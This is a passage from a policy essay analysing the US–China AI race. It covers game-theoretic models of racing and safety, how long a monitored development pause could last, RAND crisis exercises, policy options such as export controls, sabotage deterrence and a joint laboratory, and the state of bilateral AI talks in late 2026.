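| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

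The risk is lower when µ is large, since skill then matters more than cutting corners. It is always lowest when the teams don't know how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close also takes risks.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that this warning about information is too broad. In the earlier model, the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to a race between two states:

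chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

A state's lead here is its capability minus safety, compared with its rival's, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and over 99% if m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety can greatly increase the chance of winning.

When states learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart, and so compete less, or that they are close, and so cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is usually larger. It is therefore safer for states to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own, except when the race is very decisive.

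Benchmarks already show roughly how close Chinese and American AI models are. Whether this information makes the race safer depends on how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the technology builds on an existing one, because it is clearer how effort turns into success. The newest AI models fit that description fairly well, so public comparisons may be less reassuring than the general result suggests. But decisiveness in their model concerns who wins, and winning might still be worth little if the loser caught up a few months later.

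A large lead may not be safe if the rivals are hostile enough. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and co-authors in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that if the two sides are moderately hostile, or if the follower isn't very capable, the follower uses a risky technology only after catching up. A capable and bitterly hostile follower may use it while still behind.

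*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so their decisions didn't just reflect their appetite for risk. Governments may not act like players in a simplified game, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a leader can relax once it is well ahead.

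### How long a pause could last

If two powers agree to stop improving their most advanced AI, each will still worry that the other might secretly continue. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how much time a country would have to respond and how this changes during a pause. Gan considers a future period in which AI can already automate machine learning engineering.

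He starts with a version of the catch-up equation, in which the follower learns more slowly as it closes in on a halted leader. In the simplest case, the catch-up time is:

catch-up time = ln(1 + dG/b) / d

If a follower has been keeping pace with the leader and gets four-fifths of its progress from diffusion, it needs about twice its calendar lag to catch up, so a follower six months behind needs about 12 months.

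But the 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took both it and the lag from judgements by the AI Futures Project, then calculated how much diffusion would make the two consistent. With that catch-up time, in the simplest version of the model, diffusion accounts for 94% of the follower's progress if the lag is four months, 80% if it is six and 58% if it is eight. The full model, in which research speeds up over time, gives 81% for a six-month lag, but nobody has measured the true share.

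It may well be too high. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research is only as productive as the leader's would be if the leader had only 1.7% of its compute. Huawei alone makes about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. When Gan lowers the diffusion share to 41% and gives the follower more research of its own, the catch-up time falls from 12 to 7.6 months.

The next step is a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs for each country:

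| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Advance** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gan assigns a value of 1 to survival and 4 to control over the future. The countries expect to share control equally unless one breaks away. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country's expected payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control.

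If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. If they don't, the cheat gets 3.2. Cheating is therefore worse than complying once the chance of being caught in time exceeds 32%. That threshold is surprisingly low, but at that threshold a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

A government might want more protection than that. By Gan's formula, keeping a cheat's chance of success down to 10% at the start of the pause would lower each country's payoff by about 5.2. Cooperating yields a payoff only 1.5 higher than racing, so neither country would agree to that much protection.

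The agreement also becomes harder to enforce over time. Although the AI models are frozen, Gan assumes that compute continues to double every six months. A secret project that starts later has more chips and catches up faster, so inspectors have to find it sooner:

| Month of the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
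| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

After month 18.9, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth, so the countries would be better off without the agreement. By that month, the follower needs only 6.9 months to catch up, even though the capability gap is the same size as when the pause began.

If monitoring costs half as much, the countries can support the pause through month 31.8, the last date the example covers. A follower that started cheating after that would not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule at month 36. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin. At the original cost, the countries can support the pause for 18.9 months, but a two-month delay in responding to cheating reduces that to 10.9. It rises to 25.5 months instead if both countries agree to do equal safety research and can check that they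 do, because cooperation then becomes more valuable.

The reason for the shrinking time limit is more convincing than any of these dates. Whenever compute grows while the models stand still, a later cheat can move faster. How much this matters depends on the inputs:

| Change to Gan's example | How long the countries can support the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 months |
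| Diffusion provides 41% of the follower's progress | 2.5 months |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader and gets nothing from diffusion | Never |
| Leader expects 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 months |

For two equally capable countries, whether an agreement can begin and how long it can last depend on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress were enough, no agreement could begin at the original monitoring cost. If a decisive lead required 12 months of such progress, the agreement could last 12.4 months, and if it required 18 months, the agreement could last 22.8 months. So people who doubt that a short lead can be decisive have some reason to be more optimistic about agreements.

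In the main example, Gan assumes that a follower wins a lasting advantage as soon as it passes a leader that has paused. But in his simulation, a leader that waited out the whole pause would still be the first to develop AI that surpasses the best human experts, in month 39.6. If the advantage depends on reaching that point first, the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating. The assumption makes sense only if a country could do something important with a temporary lead.

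The risks in the game are also much lower than those in the simulation, where catastrophe has an 80% chance if both countries race and about 2% if both keep to the full pause. With these figures, the countries can sustain the agreement only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In the first six months, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheating rival get ahead than restart its own programme, so its threat to respond isn't believable. Greater danger can therefore make an agreement harder to enforce, even though it makes the agreement more valuable.

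Even where the countries could sustain a pause, they may not reach one. Mutual racing also remains stable in Gan's game, so a pause still requires each country to believe that the other will cooperate.

### What participants did in crisis exercises

RAND has also run exercises, each lasting about two hours, in which policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders advise an imaginary American president during an AI crisis. Rich Girven of RAND says the researchers had run 52 sessions with nine scenarios by the time the first results were published. He says the exercises are meant to help people prepare rather than to predict what will happen.

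*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. They then heard that an American company claimed to have already achieved it and wanted help from the government.

Participants' recommendations depended largely on how valuable they thought a lead would be. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a large advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those who emphasised safety were more willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

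This roughly matches the models' predictions, but it is limited evidence that beliefs about leads caused the recommendations. Someone who already favours confrontation with China may be more likely to believe that the first country to reach AGI will dominate. The researchers could test whether the beliefs have a causal effect by randomly assigning each group a briefing that predicts either a short or a long lead.

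The sample was also small. Girven's total of more than 1,400 player-hours implies about 13 people per two-hour session, so six sessions would have had around 80. It is unclear how many had ever advised a president. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) write in another *Infinite Potential* report that the 119 participants in a different exercise, about an AI-generated virus, included senior government officials, analysts and other experts.

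The scenario in Two Moonshots supplied China's decisions, so the exercise shows how people might advise an American president when they expect China to race, but not how Chinese leaders would respond to that advice. If the real situation is a stag hunt, the outcome depends as much on China's response as on the American decision.

Participants also recognised how much they didn't know. They wanted the government to be able to judge technical claims and to find out quickly whether AGI would bring a *durable* first-mover advantage. Games and exercises can show which beliefs lead to racing or restraint, but testing whether those beliefs are true requires evidence about AI itself, such as how quickly followers catch up and what a leader can do in the meantime.

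In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons or keep its systems off the internet, and the attacker could never test its plan beforehand. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain this ability might attack to prevent it.

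American scientists working on the atomic bomb put speed ahead of some safety concerns, partly because they didn't know how far Germany had got. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the bomb seriously and later said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail.

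## Policy arguments for racing, denial, sharing and joint restraint

Governments have to choose an AI policy before anyone knows how long a lead will last or what its holder could do with it. Each of the main proposals relies on a different guess:

| Policy | Belief about leads behind it |
|---|---|
| Racing | A lead will be decisive, or long enough to spend some of it on safety |
| Denial | Followers need something that the leader can withhold or destroy |
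| Spreading AI at home | Being first matters less than using AI widely |
| Sharing | A lead could be decisive, so neither side should have one |
| Agreed limits | A cheat would need long enough to get ahead that others could respond |

A government can follow several of these policies at once. The US government says it must win the race, restricts the chips China can buy, encourages businesses to use AI, and holds talks with China about safety.

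### Racing

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and says the United States and its allies must win. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known argument for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI to automate AI research and squeeze about a decade of progress into a year or less. A country that reached that point slightly earlier could be far ahead in military technology, much as the American-led coalition was when it defeated Iraq in about 100 hours of ground fighting in 1991. Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead would make AI safer. A country one or two years ahead could slow down at the most dangerous stage, but a lead of a month or two would be too short for that. Once the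 United States was clearly winning, he would have it offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs, in return for limits on the spread of the technology.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues on safety grounds that democracies should slow autocracies down for a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment, then use the extra time to build powerful AI more carefully.

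How much time a leader can use in this way depends on how long the follower takes to catch up, which the AI Futures Project put at about 12 months for a follower six months behind. But the leading American companies are often nearly level, so one that paused for six months would probably lose its place to an American competitor long before a Chinese one caught up. Amodei argues that common laws and industry standards can manage competition between companies in democratic countries. Without such rules, a national lead gives each company little time to be careful.

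In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, argues that countries should not give up safety rules to get ahead. He rejects three assumptions that he says this strategy depends on: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow development enough to matter, and that being first adds more security than careless development takes away.

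He counters the first by pointing out that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Arena fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and, in 2024, nearly 12 times as much private investment in AI.

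These figures exaggerate how far Chinese developers caught up, because percentages of Arena ratings mean very little and the best models were already close to the highest achievable score on MMLU. Measured in months, the American lead has narrowed but not disappeared.

Abiri's argument depends on how much extra lead a country gains by dropping its safety rules, so it can hold even if the lead lasts. If the rules slow development by 5%, dropping them gains about 18 days a year. Abiri thinks well-designed rules often help innovation, which could make the gain even smaller. He accepts that giving up safety might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, such as a breakthrough in defence. He and Aschenbrenner therefore disagree partly about what a short lead can do.

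In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a short lead would let a country dominate its rivals. If AI advances through a series of capability levels, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. The leader would have to be many levels ahead, and its rivals could prevent that by theft or sabotage. On a common five-level scale of computer security, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and only level five would stop the most capable states.

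Weak security hasn't ended the American lead so far. Either no rival has stolen the best models, or stealing them hasn't been enough to catch up. But a government that expected the next model to decide the balance of power would try much harder to steal it.

Some supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and that those models can do some of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the pace, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are also little use if nobody is willing to stop when a model fails them. And better models can do little to speed up legislation or international agreements.

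These are good reasons to want both sides to stop racing, but weaker reasons for one side to stop alone. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, the added dangers make a mutual race worse for both countries, but each still does better by racing, whatever the other does. Their case therefore depends on a country being able to influence whether its rival races, and they are unsure what it should do if the rival is certain to race.

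### Denying chips and threatening sabotage

Export controls are meant to lengthen a lead by slowing the follower. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best AI chip China could buy with a licence. That week the Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The rented chips may matter a great deal, since they gave China more computing power in 2026 than Huawei's new chips did, according to an estimate in ServerNews.

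Export controls work best if followers can't replace what they lose. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Abiri argues that the controls may speed up the competition they are meant to slow, and cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies in which affected firms spent more on research and filed more patents. The study suggests that controls don't simply make firms give up, though it doesn't show that any firm's chips caught up.

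The controls could slow China now and still leave it with a stronger chip industry later. Whether that tradeoff favors the United States depends on when an AI lead would matter most. Someone who expects AI to transform military power by 2030 may not care much about Chinese chipmaking in 2040. If the important effects take decades, as they did with electricity, helping to create a self-sufficient competitor could be a serious mistake.

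A much harsher form of denial appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one state tried to gain sole control of AI far beyond human ability, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might start with covert cyberattacks and eventually bomb data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction," after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the great powers are already in this position and that the threat of sabotage could discourage any state from trying to dominate.

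They also suggest ways to keep sabotage from turning into war. Governments could say in advance how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres away from cities, and allow inspections to show that they aren't making a bid for dominance.

The plan assumes that a lead could be decisive and permanent, but that rivals would see it coming in time. The second assumption is doubtful, because a state that sabotages an AI project has to act beforehand and guess how close the project is to success, whereas a state that retaliates against a nuclear attack knows the attack has happened. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether its computers are being used to serve customers or to improve the next model.

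False alarms could therefore be a serious problem. Suppose each of two powers has a 5% chance every year of wrongly concluding that the other is about to gain a decisive lead. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Inspections would reduce this risk, but they would require much of the cooperation that the threat of sabotage was supposed to replace.

Sabotage could also fail, because bombing a data centre destroys chips but not copies of the model stored elsewhere or what the researchers know. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue against racing, say the threat of sabotage might keep a leader from getting far enough ahead to dominate. They also list preventive war among the catastrophes that racing could cause. Both points are reasonable, since the same threat can make a lead less valuable and more dangerous to pursue.

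### Spreading AI at home

A government that accepts Ding's view of general-purpose technologies would train large numbers of ordinary engineers, help small firms adopt AI and improve the data and computing services they need. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets adoption targets for new AI devices and agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

A country with a worse AI model could gain more than a country with the best one if it used AI for more of its tasks. Suppose the best model cuts the cost of a task by 30%, and one several months older cuts it by 25%. A country that uses the best model for a fifth of its tasks saves 6% overall, while one that uses the older model for two-fifths saves 10%.

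The policy also fits with caution, because a country that doesn't need to be first can spend longer testing its models. But the policy fails if progress in frontier AI compounds. If the best model in the example improved until it cut costs by 60% while the older one stayed at 25%, the first country would save 12% and move ahead without using AI more widely. Sytsma's simulations for RAND suggest that wide use alone would rarely create a runaway lead, while self-reinforcing progress at the frontier often would. Wide use also does little to protect a country from a rival with a decisive weapon.

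The two aims can conflict. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) lists three questions that American officials faced in July 2026: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get more of the world to use American AI. Tight control may protect the lead, but it gives foreign customers a reason to choose Chinese models. Banning cheap Chinese models at home could slow adoption by American businesses.

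### A joint laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) accept that a lead in AI could bring unassailable military dominance, and conclude that neither country should have such a lead. They argue that a country that fell behind might attack before its rival's advantage became permanent, so both would be safer if they got transformative AI at the same time.

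One argument against disarmament is that countries that give up advanced AI also give up new medicines and economic growth, whereas countries that build fewer missiles can spend the money on hospitals. AI is easier to share than missiles, though, because the leader can copy a model and still have it. A simple promise to share wouldn't be credible, since either country could secretly keep a better model and hand over a worse one.

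Goldstein and Salib propose that the US and Chinese governments jointly fund the best AI laboratory in the world, perhaps by merging a company such as OpenAI with one such as DeepSeek. It would hire the top researchers from both countries and have more compute than anyone else. Each country would receive its own version of the same model. As long as the laboratory stayed at the frontier, both would know they weren't behind. The two countries would also split the compute for running models roughly equally, because a model is of limited use to a country that can run far fewer copies than its rival.

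An equal split would require the United States to give up a lot of compute. If it has ten times as much AI compute as China and all of it runs models, the United States would transfer 45% of its total, and China would have more than five times as much as before. American companies also built most of that compute for their own customers.

Sharing would make it easier for a country to cheat by running a secret project. Under a pause, a follower that secretly continued would first have to catch up with the leader, whereas each country in a joint laboratory would already have the frontier model and researchers who knew how it worked. But the secret project would still have to outpace the best-funded laboratory in the world, so sharing is safer if progress depends mainly on scale than if a few secret ideas are enough to get ahead.

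Short leads also weaken the safety argument for the joint laboratory. Goldstein and Salib expect it to take more care over safety because its owners wouldn't be racing each other. But if outside companies were only a few months behind, the laboratory couldn't slow down for long without losing its lead. It would have to race those companies, or the two governments would have to restrain them.

### Agreed limits

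The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* (2026) proposes joint restraint. Gan used several of the group's judgements to calculate how long countries could support a pause, and found that the faster a secret project could catch up, the less time inspectors would have to find it.

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

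Laboratories can't keep to a limit unless they can measure it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity is closely related to the loss that Gundlach and colleagues used, and can hide large differences in ability in the same way.

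Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit based on perplexity would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company at the limit could then keep improving its models without breaking the rule.

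Even with a better measure, a limit that applied only to the leaders might not last. The developers of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo are about three and six months behind by Raschka's count. If the leaders stopped, these developers could probably reach the limit in about a year or less, and an agreement that left them out would not keep them from passing it.

Adding parties makes an agreement more fragile. If each party independently has a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all of them do is 90% with two parties, 60% with ten and 36% with twenty. Governments could reduce the number of parties by monitoring large data centres instead of every developer, because training a frontier model still takes a very large number of chips. As training costs fall, though, more developers will be able to reach any fixed limit with the chips they have.

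Short leads make one part of cooperation easier, because a country that expects to recover from falling behind has less to fear if another country cheats. But today's leads are short partly because companies sell their models, publish research and lose staff to competitors. A secret government project, such as a military programme, would do much less of this, so followers who catch up with OpenAI in months could take longer to catch up with it.

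### US–China talks as of December 2026

The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. They have announced no limit on the capabilities of either country's models.

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials saw the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. This knowledge would be valuable even without a treaty, because each side's fears depend on how far ahead it thinks the other is.

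In September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to China, but the talks left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue within the two countries' regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that week, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another round of the dialogue in November, according to *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

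President Xi told President Trump that their countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, and that they should use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other (Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026)). Trump, by contrast, said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

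China also wants a wider forum than bilateral talks. When a reporter asked whether the dialogue with Washington was enough to govern AI worldwide, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the United Nations should be the main channel, but that China was willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). At the 2023 AI summit in Britain, Chinese vice minister Wu Zhaohui said all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI. Abiri reads China's position as a warning against any framework that might contain its progress.

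This could make it hard to agree to freeze AI at its present level. The leader may worry that a freeze will give the follower time to catch up, while the follower may worry that it will make the leader's advantage permanent. China might more readily accept a limit set well above the current frontier, because it could catch up before reaching the limit, but such a limit would do less to reduce the risks from the next few models.

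By November, the American plans for the dialogue had become more specific. Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them. Such an exchange could reduce risks without either side giving up its lead, though if it were detailed, each side would also learn something about the other's best models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Bessent, they agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no major military operation should begin without one. Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding seems to cover much more. It would also be hard to verify, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a person made a decision or just approved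 what a machine recommended.

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it mentions no agreement about military decisions. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

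Competition continued throughout the talks. The Commerce Department introduced new chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The day after the meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who thought the chip restrictions would test the improvement in relations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
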